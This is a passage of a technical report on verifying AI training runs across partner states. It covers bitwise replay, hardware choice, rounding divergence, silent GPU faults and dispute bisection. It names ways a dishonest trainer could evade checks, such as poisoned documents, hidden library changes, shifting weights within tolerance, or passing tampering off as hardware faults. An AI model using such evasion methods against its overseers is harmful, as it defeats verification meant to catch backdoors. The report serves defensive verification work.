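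That test had no category for a change of chip maker, but ByteDance's teams use OpGuard to check work on different kinds of chip, including NPUs (chips designed for neural networks). When they first apply it to a new model or chip, they typically find 2 to 10 harmless differences, for example in padding that the model never reads. An engineer needs two or three minutes to recognize each one and can then filter it out. A member state should agree in advance on which parts of memory count, because a hash that included unused padding could fail over a harmless difference.

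The available precedent for repeating a complete training run on another maker's chips is much looser. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers repeated the main training stage of Olmo 3 7B, and the one after it, on TPUs. The Allen Institute for AI had trained the original on GPUs with PyTorch and published the data, code, settings, checkpoints and logs. The engineers used the loss curve and tests on held-out data to show that the models matched. A member state could aim for the same result with ordinary software and another maker's chips, but a backdoor could easily go undetected in such a comparison.

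### Buying the same kind of cluster

To match the original cluster, the member state needs not only chips with the same name but also servers with the same number of GPUs, a network on which NCCL builds the same rings and trees, and the original run's drivers and software. It doesn't need the original machines. But two chips of the same NVIDIA generation gave different results in Cankaya's inference tests, so the member state should choose chips by running a test rather than rely on the maker's product families.

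In the simplest case, the state also buys as many chips as the original run used. That would be 48 H100s for Open-1B, 768 GPUs for the default Nemotron set-up, and many more for a leading model. A state with fewer chips would have to make each GPU do the work of several and reproduce the original collectives in software. This is still easier than using another maker's chips, because the kernels and matrix units already match.

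Export controls could prevent the purchase. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, and a state that has good relations with the US at the start of the project may have lost them by the time it wants to check a run. Chip makers also replace their products every few years, so by the time anyone suspects tampering, the original chip may be out of production and its drivers no longer supported. A newer chip can sometimes stand in for it, as the B200 could for the H100 in a BF16 run.

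Identical hardware also gives a less independent check. If the maker's chips or closed libraries contain a hidden fault, both clusters will have it and their results will agree. Cankaya would have each government distrust any chip, even after inspection, unless its own country made and assembled it. Few countries could do that for AI chips. Inspection is unreliable because a backdoor can be very hard to see. Researchers have built one by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

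A joint project could avoid supply problems by ordering spare servers with the original cluster and storing them in another member's territory. Its engineers should replay a few recorded steps on the spare servers while the training is still running. If a driver or cable causes a mismatch, they can compare the two clusters directly.

### Renting time on the original cluster

The original cluster already has the right chips, wiring and libraries, so a replay there avoids most technical problems and requires only machine time. But the member state has to rely on the host it suspects.

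Suppose somebody hid a change in the data-loading software that added ten documents to the batch at step 40,000. The member state brings the recorded state from step 39,999 and the agreed batch, and reruns step 40,000. If the hidden change is still on the machines, it adds the same ten documents, so the result matches the record bit for bit and the replay appears to confirm that nobody tampered with the run.

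Cankaya describes a safeguard for using fast machines that the checker doesn't trust. A small trusted computer sends them only the inputs, so they can't simply copy the claimed output. It then compares their results with that output itself. This helps with a stranger's cluster, but in the example the hidden change produces the expected answer without access to it. The host may also have kept the old results, since one complete training state of Open-1B, including its weights and optimizer averages, takes only about 16 GB.

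The member state would therefore have to take control of the machines during the check. It would erase them, install its own copy of the software, disconnect them from outside networks and post guards. To test whether a machine is empty, Cankaya suggests filling all its memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it within a time limit. A machine that still held other data would lack some of the pieces, and fetching them from elsewhere would take measurably longer.

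Cankaya expects the test to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred AI chips and several hours for their built-in drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and Cankaya lists storage that nobody can erase as an open question. Even a small amount of such storage would matter, because ten documents could fit in well under a megabyte. Guards and a clean installation would make cheating harder, but the state should also check a few of the matrix products on its own processors.

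Renting a cluster of the same kind from a company with no connection to the original host removes much of this risk. Withholding the expected output is then useful, since the new host has neither the hidden change nor the old results. However, the new host would gain access to the project's weights and code, so the other partners would have to agree. Large numbers of one particular chip may also be hard to find, and cloud operators usually decide where in their network a customer's servers are.

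### A data centre that everyone trusts

Proposals for international agreements, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, often assign the replay to a site that all parties have accepted in advance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a plan in which governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in existing data centres and create a "mutually verified data center" that can run computations without revealing private data. According to the report, it could be possible to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

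A site that compares results exactly needs chips that match the originals, unless the run used portable arithmetic or the site can emulate the original hardware. The approximate method of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud avoids this requirement by accepting small differences. Cankaya wants exact results but says identical hardware isn't necessary. The operator would keep the records needed for emulation. The site could then emulate the original chips, or run the calculations on real ones without trusting them and compare the results on a trusted computer.

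Cankaya's plan places the check inside the operator's data centre, where it might take up as little as three server racks. Three small clusters, cut off from outside networks, would receive the same inputs. The operator would trust one cluster, the checker another and a third party the last. No result would leave the room unless the results from all three clusters agreed. The clusters should come from different suppliers and share as little hardware and software as possible, so that one flaw can't affect them all.

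This conflicts with the fifth view. If the three clusters use different chips, at most one will match the original hardware, and the others will have to emulate it, which nobody has yet done for a full training step of a large language model. If all three use the original chip, they can replay the training directly but may share that chip's flaws. Using the original chip in all three seems better when a partner is suspected of tampering, because someone who altered the data or code at one site is unlikely to control the chip's design as well.

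Secrecy is a smaller problem for a joint project than for rivals. Much of Cankaya's design, including one-way links and optical splitters, is meant to stop the checker from stealing the operator's weights and data. Partners who have a right to both could do without most of this equipment. They would still have to agree on who guards the site, who installs the software and who may order a replay, because a member who controlled all three could falsify the check as easily as the original host could falsify the run.

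The partners should also build the site before training begins. Once one partner has accused another, the accused partner has a strong incentive to delay buying the chips and to dispute how the site is run.

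## Does a rounding difference stay small during training?

The first disagreement is over whether a rounding difference stays small after the step in which it arises. If it does, a member state could repeat a whole run on other chips, and a close match at the end would be meaningful evidence. If it grows, only short replays can closely match the original. In most measurements, the weights drift far apart while the model's average scores hardly change, so the answer depends on whether the checker compares weights or scores.

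### How a difference passes from step to step

Two machines that round one sum differently end the step with slightly different weights. They then compute the next gradient from those different weights, so their results would differ even if all later arithmetic were exact.

For plain gradient descent, a little calculus gives the size of this effect. Let d be the difference between the two sets of weights in one direction, h the curvature of the loss in that direction (its second derivative), η the learning rate and e the new rounding difference. After one step,

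d ← (1 − ηh) d + e

The old difference shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards, like the bottom of a bowl, so that ηh is between 0 and 2. It grows where the loss curves downwards, because h is negative. With ηh = −0.01, it grows by 1% per step, or about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. It also grows if ηh is above 2, because each update overshoots.

In a model with a single layer, the usual loss never curves downwards. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed the starting weights of such models by one bit and found that they stayed close to the originals throughout training, but deeper models did not. The non-linear functions between a deeper model's layers make the curvature depend on the weights, so the formula holds only while d is tiny. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derived exponential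 growth from a similar approximation, but the distances in their training runs didn't follow it.

### Operations that magnify a difference

Some optimizers turn tiny gradients into full-sized updates. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, and in the first step this makes the update η · g / (|g| + 10⁻⁸). Suppose the gradient for one weight is a sum that almost cancels, and rounding gives it opposite signs on two machines. With a learning rate of 0.001:

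| | Machine A | Machine B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Update in plain gradient descent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| First update in AdamW | 0.00095 | −0.00091 | 0.0019 |

Later in the run, AdamW's averages contain many earlier gradients, so one flipped sign matters less. Kwok and colleagues did find that Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, made image classifiers less stable, though they suspect this has to do with the shape of the loss around the weights.

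Rounding to a coarse format can erase a difference or, near a midpoint, magnify it. In FP4, where the next value above 2 is 3, the numbers 2.3000 and 2.3002 both round to 2, but 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3, so the difference grows 5,000-fold. When values are spread evenly, about one pair in 5,000 straddles the midpoint, so the average difference stays the same. But the distance between two sets of numbers is usually measured by adding squared differences, which gives the rare large ones more weight. The root-mean-square difference after rounding is √(δG), where δ is the original difference and G is the gap between neighboring values. Here it rises from 0.0002 to 0.014. In BF16, where the gap at this size is about 0.016, it would rise only to 0.0018.

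This fits the 18-fold difference between MXFP4 and BF16 that Rhyner and colleagues found when they moved from two GPUs to four. They also had Qwen3-8B answer 32 questions one at a time on a single GPU, then in batches of four on four GPUs. In deterministic BF16, 25 of the answers stayed the same, while none did in MXFP4 without exact sums. Text generation itself adds to the growth of a difference, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that answers diverged much less in FP32 than in BF16.

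Longer sums give rounding more chances to differ. In *The Integer Alibi* (2026), two implementations of the same FP8 matrix product gave different values for 8.2% of the outputs with sums of 512 terms and for 52.7% with sums of 32,768. With 8-bit integers, at most four outputs in 524,288 differed at any sum length.

When a token switches experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the next update also changes different weights. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which one program generated the model's answers in FP8 and another trained the model in BF16. The two programs' expert choices drifted further apart over the training steps until the run collapsed. This is an extreme case, because FP8 and BF16 results differ far more than results from two chips using the same format, but it shows that routing differences can build up.

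### From one changed bit to a different model

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with identical settings, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount FP32 allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 points after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

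They then trained 100 models for each source of randomness. When only the timing of operations on the GPU varied, two models disagreed on 10.5% of test images on average. When everything varied, including the starting weights and the data order, they disagreed on 10.7%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) similarly reports 5.14% disagreement after multiplying a single weight by 1.001, compared with 5.19% for entirely different seeds. Zhuang and colleagues also did early work on runs that give different results with every seed fixed.

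Kwok and colleagues later tested when during training a model is this sensitive. They trained an image classifier up to some point, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both deterministically to the end. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A barrier near zero means both models ended up in the same low-loss region. At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to create a large barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same change had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large changes still had an effect.

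This supports the fourth view's suggestion that replays from the middle of a run may stay close. But a replay on other chips introduces new rounding differences at every step, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. Summers and Dinneen's tests are closer to a replay in this respect. They switched on the usual sources of randomness only after 50 of 500 passes and left them on, and the final models' accuracy varied almost as much as when the randomness was on from the start.

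Fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from scratch. Kwok and colleagues found that trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, though some language models became less stable with more training.

### Training a billion-weight model again

The best recent measurement for language models is by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They retrained a model with a billion weights from DataDecide, a public collection by the Allen Institute for AI, twice from the same starting weights with the same data order. Each run covered 100 billion tokens in 69,369 steps. Both reruns used H200 GPUs, whereas the original used another type of GPU and different library versions. Neither rerun used a deterministic mode.

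Chang and colleagues also compared three short runs with the same seed to see where such runs start to differ. After the first step, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors already differed, by about 2.5 millionths of the weights' size. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%, more than 7,000 times larger. It grew by an average of about 9% per step, although part of that growth probably comes from the learning rate, which normally rises at the start of a run. The loss, logged to four digits, first differed between step 7 and step 26.

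By step 2,500, the full reruns were about 85% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. The table gives their final distances, measured as ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖. For two sets of weights with equal norm at an angle θ, this distance is √(2 − 2 cos θ). Unrelated weights are almost at right angles, so they are about √2, or 1.41, apart.

| Model | Distance from the original | Loss on unseen text | Average benchmark score |
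|---|---|---|---|
| First rerun, same seed | 1.34 | 2.649 | 58.1% |
| Second rerun, same seed | 1.34 | 2.652 | 57.8% |
| Original runs with three different seeds (average scores) | 1.42 | 2.655 | 57.9% |

Changing the hardware added little to the difference between runs. The two reruns used the same cluster and software, yet they ended 1.32 apart, almost as far as each was from the original. A deterministic mode could have made the two reruns identical, but it could not have made them match a run on other chips.

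Chang and colleagues fine-tuned each of twelve models twice, dividing part of the work among the GPUs differently the second time. The two versions of each model ended about a quarter as far apart as versions trained on the examples in a different order, and they behaved practically the same. A joint project that fine-tunes an existing model can therefore expect a much closer match than one that trains from scratch.

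### Changing the chips or the layout

Developers who move training to other chips usually check that the loss stays about the same. *H2* (2025), which describes training on more than 1,000 chips of different makes, accepts a chip if its loss is on average within 1.5% of an A100's. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares losses for one of the Ling 2.0 language models, and *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) compares them for runs on AMD chips, NVIDIA chips and both together. *MindVL* (2025) also compares the finished models' test scores. *Heterogeneous Parallelism for Multimodal Large Language Model Training* (2026) varies the layout instead of the chips.

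| Source | What changed | Training | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H2* | A100 to four other kinds of chip | 20 billion weights, 300 steps | Average loss error of 0.39% to 1.2% |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to other GPUs | Ling-flash-2.0 | Loss differences around zero, with a mean within one-thousandth |
| *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* | AMD, NVIDIA and mixed clusters | 7 and 8 billion weights, 500 steps | Loss curves closely overlap |
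| *MindVL* | NVIDIA-based software to Huawei's Ascend chips | A model for images and text | Test scores within 1.5 |
| *Heterogeneous Parallelism for Multimodal Large Language Model Training* | Layout and placement on GPUs | A model for images and text | Loss curves closely overlap |
| Rhyner and colleagues | MI350X to GB200, ordinary MXFP4 | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | Median loss difference of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, at most 13% and 20% |
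| Rhyner and colleagues | One GPU to changing layouts, MXFP4 without exact sums | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | Loss differences of up to 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on code |

The two tests by Rhyner and colleagues have the tightest controls. In the comparison of chips, both runs started from the same weights and optimizer state and read the same tokens in the same order. They also used the same arithmetic, except in the matrix products and attention. The losses differed from step 0, before any weight had changed, so part of the gap comes from the forward pass and not from growth during training. Each step covered only 4,096 tokens, which probably makes the largest differences larger than they would be with a normal batch.

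In the layout test, the run without CertiSum's exact sums never matched its one-GPU reference again after the first change of layout. A control run that stopped and restarted at the same points but stayed on one GPU kept matching the reference, so the restarts did not cause the mismatch.

A large gap in the loss can have a cause other than rounding. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts project on thousands of devices in which the loss differed substantially between two hardware platforms. The engineers gave both platforms the same settings, weights and data, compared the forward passes, and fixed a problem, after which the loss curves agreed. A member state that sees a gap of several percent in ordinary 16-bit training should look for this kind of mistake first.

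Honest runs can also exceed a limit that looks generous. Chang and colleagues expected a rerun of a smaller, 150-million-weight model to stay within 1% of the original's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on eleven sets of text. The largest gap was 4.7%. When they repeated the run on their own hardware, the two reruns differed by up to 15.6% on one set.

### Similar scores from different models

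Two models can have the same loss and very different weights because the loss is an average over many predictions, and many sets of weights do about equally well on it. Some of these sets even compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves many weights but leaves every output the same.

Differences in neuron order do not seem to explain why repeated runs diverge, though. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one model to match the other as closely as possible, and the loss barrier stayed as high as before. The models had learned different functions that were about equally accurate.

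These differences appear in individual answers. Summers and Dinneen's models varied by only about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, but any two of them classified about one image in ten differently. Chang and colleagues gave their original model and its reruns the same safety training. The reruns and the original then agreed only slightly more than models from different seeds did on which harmful requests to refuse.

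For the member state, a second full run is therefore a poor check on the first. Any limit on the distance between the final weights would have to be so wide that a model trained from another seed would also pass. Nearly every competent model trained on similar data would pass a limit on the difference in test scores. The angle between the weights is somewhat informative, since the cosine was 0.11 for the first same-seed rerun and 0.0004 for different seeds. But that similarity probably comes from the shared starting weights, and a run with a few added documents would have it too.

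### Restarting from recorded checkpoints

Replaying from recorded checkpoints, as in the fourth view, stops this growth at the end of each segment. If a member state replays all of Open-1B's 100-step segments on other chips, the difference grows for only 100 steps at a time, rather than 80,957.

Early in training, checkpoints a hundred steps apart may still be too far apart. In the short runs by Chang and colleagues, the weights differed by 2% of their size by step 100. If training had moved the weights by 10% of their size by then, the error would be a fifth of the movement, ten times the tolerance of 0.02 in the earlier example. The results of Kwok and colleagues also suggest that training is most sensitive in its first 0.5%. For Open-1B that is about 400 steps, which contain only four regular checkpoints. A joint project that plans to use approximate replays should save checkpoints much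 more often at the start and measure how quickly honest runs diverge there.

Restarting doesn't make a bitwise match possible, because ordinary software on another maker's chips already gives different results within a single step.

It also discards only the checker's own differences and keeps any that are in the record. Suppose someone on the original cluster shifts the weights before each checkpoint, always within the tolerance. Each replay passes, and the next one starts from the shifted weights. Open-1B has about 810 segments, so shifts in the same direction could add up to 810 times the tolerance if training did nothing to undo them.

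## What a match or a mismatch proves about tampering

Some researchers take any difference in the bits of a finished replay as evidence that something went wrong, while others regard a small difference as harmless. For a member state that suspects a partner, a mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, because large training runs also go wrong by accident, for example when a chip wears out.

### An exact match

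If a replayed step matches in every bit, the recorded result follows from the recorded state, batch and code. Donaghy and colleagues argue that when every step matches, an auditor knows that the makers trained the model exactly as they declared. They acknowledge that a full match doesn't remove biases from the model. If the declared data contained a backdoor, the replay would reproduce it.

The state therefore has to combine the replay with other checks:

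| What somebody did | Result of the replay | What else the state has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on extra documents and left them out of the record | Mismatch at those steps | Nothing |
| Added documents to the agreed data before training | Match | The contents of the data |
| Ran altered code but recorded the agreed version | Mismatch wherever the change affected the numbers | Nothing |
| Hid a change in a library that both sides use | Match | The library's source code |
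| Edited the weights between two steps | Match for each step replayed from its own recorded start | Whether each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended |
| Tampered with a step that nobody replayed | None | That step |

The start and end of the run also need checking. The starting weights have to come from the agreed random seed, because previously trained weights could contain anything. The last recorded state has to match the model that the partners received.

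An exact match is strong evidence that the cluster used the recorded batch, because it appears hard to find a different batch that gives the same result. Suliman and colleagues prove that, in a simple type of network, two different single examples never give the same gradient. Different batches of several examples can do so in theory, but the ones they constructed contained pixel values that no real image could have, and they conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible. The gradients from their constructed batches also agreed only to about 10⁻⁷, which would fail a bitwise comparison.

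### A close match

A close match is weaker evidence because one changed example has very little effect on a large batch. The gradient for a batch of b examples is the average of b separate gradients. Replacing an example with gradient g by one with gradient g′ changes the average by

(g′ − g) / b

Open-1B's usual batch has 1,152 passages. If g′ − g is as large as the average gradient, replacing one passage changes the average by about 0.09%. Gradients of single passages vary a lot, so the difference could be ten times larger, which would make the change about 0.9%. In the earlier estimate for a small image model, BF16 rounding alone in an honest run came to about 0.7% of the movement in a step. A tolerance of 2% would hide a change of either size.

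Suliman and colleagues compared the errors caused by tampering with those caused by rounding. They tested published attacks in which a dishonest trainer replaces examples in the record and blames the remaining difference on hardware. The trainer chooses replacements that change the update as little as possible, so a careless change would usually be easier to detect. The table compares the errors from these attacks with the largest error from honest training.

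| Format | Whole batch replaced | One example replaced |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 and FP16 | At least 10,000 times larger | About 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| BF16 | About 100 times larger | Between the same size and about 10 times larger, in batches of 100 |

A replaced example was hardest to notice when the model already predicted it well, because its gradient was small. Replacements early in training were easier to notice.

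Suliman and colleagues conclude that a checker who measures honest errors carefully can catch the attacks they tested, but their largest model had fewer than six million weights. The honest errors used for the table come mostly from replays on the same GPU. Moving to another GPU made the FP32 errors 10 to 100 times larger, which narrows the gap between honest errors and those caused by attacks. If BF16 errors grew as much, even a replaced batch might be hard to tell from rounding error.

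Arun and colleagues, whose own system requires exact matches, consider approximate tests suitable only for low-value work. They note that researchers have already defeated published approximate tests. A few poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so a test that misses small changes to the data may miss the whole attack.

Repeating the replay on more machines has limited benefit. Averaging the results reduces the checker's own rounding errors but doesn't remove the original cluster's errors, which are part of the record.

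Comparing the loss is an even weaker test. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, compared the same training on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs with one of them faulty, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs changed the loss more than the faulty GPU did. In another test, changing a tenth of the tensor values by as much as 10% initially moved the loss by less than 5%.

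Tolerances on individual tensors work better but still miss small errors. Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace, the approximate tool described earlier, on 20 bugs they had found in production with OpGuard's bitwise comparisons. TTrace detected 11. Some of the nine it missed changed only a few numbers, and by less than the tool allows for rounding.

### A mismatch

With exact comparison, it is hard to tell tampering from an honest mistake. Zhou and colleagues attribute the production cases they report to software bugs and faulty hardware, and mention no sabotage.

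Faulty hardware is the more awkward cause of a mismatch. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. Zheng and colleagues cite a report by Meta that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours during training on 16,000 GPUs, and that silent corruption in GPUs caused about 1.4% of the failures, or roughly one every eight days. Google observes a case every week or two in its TPU clusters. Engineers can go back to a checkpoint when they notice an error, but the errors they miss stay in the run's record.

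Many faults are hard to notice. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later, as the chips aged. Standard hardware tools found 30% of the faulty GPUs in their comparison, and a common stress test found 20%. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal. OpGuard has detected more than 21 cases of silent corruption, and Zhou and colleagues describe 21 machines that had all passed their makers' health checks.

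Standard tests miss these faulty GPUs because a fault may appear only with a particular kernel, number format or range of inputs. Zheng and colleagues tested several number formats on four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four were correct in BF16 on the matrix units, but two gave wrong results with 8-bit integers. Open-1B's integer products are therefore exact only on a healthy chip.

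Suppose that a GPU makes such a mistake at step t. The cluster then records

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, bₜ) + e

where e is the effect of the mistake on the training state. A correct machine computes F without e, so it can't match the record, however carefully it imitates the original layout and rounding. The original GPU may not match it either. In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of them, and not always at the same step. Across the faulty GPUs, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million.

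The step after the mistake starts from the recorded state, so it matches again. The member state sees one mismatched step among matching ones, as it would if somebody had added documents to a single batch. Where the error starts may help to tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which one wrong bit sent a token to the wrong expert, and the program failed about 30 operations later. A hardware mistake like this begins in one operation on one GPU, whereas extra documents change the inputs before the first operation. This difference is useful evidence but not proof, because a saboteur would want to make a change look like a fault.

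Cankaya calls this the attribution problem in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. A state that wants to cheat without being caught will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a party could pass off half of its detected changes as malfunctions, the left side would be halved. But a checker who treated every technical bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to study typical false alarms in advance and agree on a procedure that discloses more information at each stage until it ends in a finding of error or malice.

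### Keeping faults out of the record

The best time to deal with a mismatch is during training. Zheng and colleagues describe SDCHunter, a ByteDance tool that starts when engineers see something suspicious, such as a loss spike. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same training data, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between pipeline stages. ByteDance trains in a deterministic mode, so two healthy halves produce identical hashes. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, a third group of spare machines repeats the work. Training resumes within an hour without the suspect machines, and engineers identify the faulty GPU afterwards. The tool has found 40 faulty GPUs so far.

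SDCHunter can't help with a fault that causes no visible trouble, because nobody would know to run the tool. A joint project could cover some of those cases by having another member's machines replay steps during the run. When a step didn't match, both sides would repeat it on different chips. If the new result agreed with the replay, the cluster would discard the bad step and continue from the corrected state. The final record would then contain only steps that a correct machine can reproduce, and nobody could keep a change in the model by calling it a hardware fault. The replays would have to keep up with training, though, or the cluster would discard many good steps along with the bad one.

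Repeating a step also works as a repair. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained language models with up to 1.3 billion weights and recomputed the latest step when they found a suspicious update, which effectively limited the damage. Small errors deserve the same treatment as large ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates, and that the errors that look largest at first are not necessarily the most harmful.

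A mismatch found only after training is harder to resolve, because correcting it would mean repeating the rest of the run. The project can retest the GPU that did the work, using the original data, if it has logged which GPU computed what and kept any GPUs it removed. But a GPU that fails once in 100 million replays will almost certainly look healthy. Some honest mismatches will never be explained, so the partners should decide before training how to handle them. For example, they could agree to retrain from the last checkpoint before an unexplained step if that step comes late in the run.

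### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose the original run used portable arithmetic, so all honest machines should produce the same bits, but the member state repeats the whole run and gets a different model. The host of the original cluster insists its result is correct. Verde, the procedure by Arun and colleagues, settles this dispute without a third full run. If both sides started from the same state and ended in different ones, then at some step they must have begun in the same state and finished in different ones, and only that step is in dispute.

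The classic way to find it is bisection. The two sides compare state hashes halfway through the run. If the hashes agree, they search the second half, and otherwise they search the first. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes at most 17 halvings, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. In this example, the results first differ at step 70,001:

| Halving | Hashes compared after step | Result | Steps left to search |
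|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Same | 50,000 |
| 2 | 75,000 | Different | 25,000 |
| 3 | 62,500 | Same | 12,500 |
| 4 | 68,750 | Same | 6,250 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 70,000 | Same | 2 |
| 17 | 70,001 | Different | 1 |

Verde uses fewer rounds by comparing many hashes at once. If both sides saved 100 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, they first find the disputed stretch between two checkpoints. They retrain that stretch, saving 100 states within it, and narrow the dispute to ten steps. One more round identifies the single step. Each side retrains only about 1% of the run. If both had hashed every step, as Gensyn did for Open-1B, they could find the step without retraining anything. A member state that replays single steps from recorded states already knows which step is in dispute.

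The two sides then list the operations in that step in a fixed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. In Verde, the state hash is itself built from these hashes, so neither side can change its account once it has given the state hash. The referee looks for the first operation on which the lists differ and handles it according to what differs:

| First difference | How the referee decides | Possible causes |
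|---|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | Compares them with the agreed model | Altered code or the wrong software version |
| An input | Checks it against the hash of the data or starting state, or against an earlier output that both sides accept | Different data or altered weights |
| The output | Recomputes the operation | A faulty chip, a software bug or a false record |

The referee has to calculate anything only in the last case, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large operation further.

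If at least one side is honest and its machines work correctly, the referee accepts that side's result. If both sides are wrong, the referee still accepts one of the wrong results. Arun and colleagues call the loser dishonest, but an honest host with a faulty GPU would lose too. If the GPU erred only once, the host would get the correct result when it repeated the step and could not defend its original record.

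### Who could be the referee

In Verde, the referee can be the customer who ordered the work. A member state that has accused its partner can hardly judge its own case, so the referee would have to be either a member with no stake in the dispute, a joint body or an outside institution. The mutually verified data centre described in *Verification for International AI Governance* could also serve as referee.

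Using an outside referee could expose sensitive information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the information needed to rerun work could one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Ideally, the trusted site would report only whether the work matched. Settling a dispute about one operation exposes far less than a full replay, because the referee sees a few tensors instead of the whole model and its data.

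Choosing a chip is easier than for a full replay, because a single operation is small enough for every member state to recompute on a processor it trusts. For a run like Open-1B's, this could be an ordinary processor from any of several makers. For a run that used an H100's usual arithmetic, the states would need either a healthy H100 or a simulator such as Hawkeye. They should agree on the simulator before training, because otherwise the losing side could say the simulator is wrong.

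If all the states can repeat the decisive calculation, they don't have to trust the referee's arithmetic. They still need someone to make sure both sides hand over their hashes on time and to judge whether the wrong result was an accident.

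## What replay costs and how much of a run it can cover

The remaining disagreement is about overhead, which falls on different parties depending on the method. Fixed-order and exact arithmetic slow down the original run, so the partners bear that overhead even if nobody checks anything. Imitating the original chips adds almost no overhead to that run but makes every check more work for the member state.

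### What the original run pays

| Method | Slowdown | Measured on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower | Training, 1.6 billion weights, 8 to 48 H100s | PyTorch in BF16 |
| CertiSum | 11.8–60.5% with larger inputs, 15.4–77.3% with smaller ones | Training steps, 8 to 14 billion weights, 1 to 4 MI350Xs | The same MXFP4 software without exact sums |
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | About 2%, for reruns in the same layout only | FP8 and FP4 | Non-deterministic mode |
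| EasyScale | Under 1% on one type of GPU, 236% across types | Image models, for the second figure | Ordinary training |
| TBIK with batch-invariant kernels | 22–63% | Inference, 8 billion weights, four H20s | Ordinary BF16 inference |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | "Minimal", no figure | Training, up to 1.6 trillion weights | Not stated |

The figures for Megatron Core and EasyScale come from a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues.

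Open-1B is by far the slowest. Its software used about 5% of the H100s' peak arithmetic speed, while ordinary PyTorch reached 27–41% in tests by Donaghy and colleagues. The gap was widest on a single server and narrowed on six only because PyTorch lost more time to the cluster's slow network, so a project with a fast network would probably see a slowdown closer to 6.8 times.

Those tests also left out the state hash, which took about 6 seconds per step on any number of servers. That was 5% of the step time on one server and 21% on six, because the extra servers shortened everything else. With hashing, the full cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for PyTorch without hashing. Open-1B took 27.8 days to train, and PyTorch would have needed about four days. Donaghy and colleagues computed the hashes outside the GPUs and expect to save nearly all of the 6 seconds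 by moving that work onto the GPUs.

Gensyn's all-reduce between servers was 1.13 times slower than NCCL's on two servers, 1.59 times slower on four and 3.54 times slower on six. Its pairing scheme needs extra exchanges when the number of servers is not a power of two, so a project could avoid part of the slowdown by using eight servers instead of six.

Slow training can also mean a weaker model. Partly because of the overhead, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as the Allen Institute for AI used for its similar-sized OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

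CertiSum's overhead depends on which number format the project would otherwise have used. For a project that already planned to train in MXFP4, CertiSum adds the 12–60% in the table. Compared with BF16, it took between 0% and 19% less time, approximately, with larger inputs, but could be up to 36% slower with smaller ones. CertiSum steps also took 16–22% longer on source code than on web text, mostly because of extra checking and exact recomputation, while the time for ordinary MXFP4 and BF16 steps barely changed. A project should therefore measure the overhead on its own data before it sets a budget.

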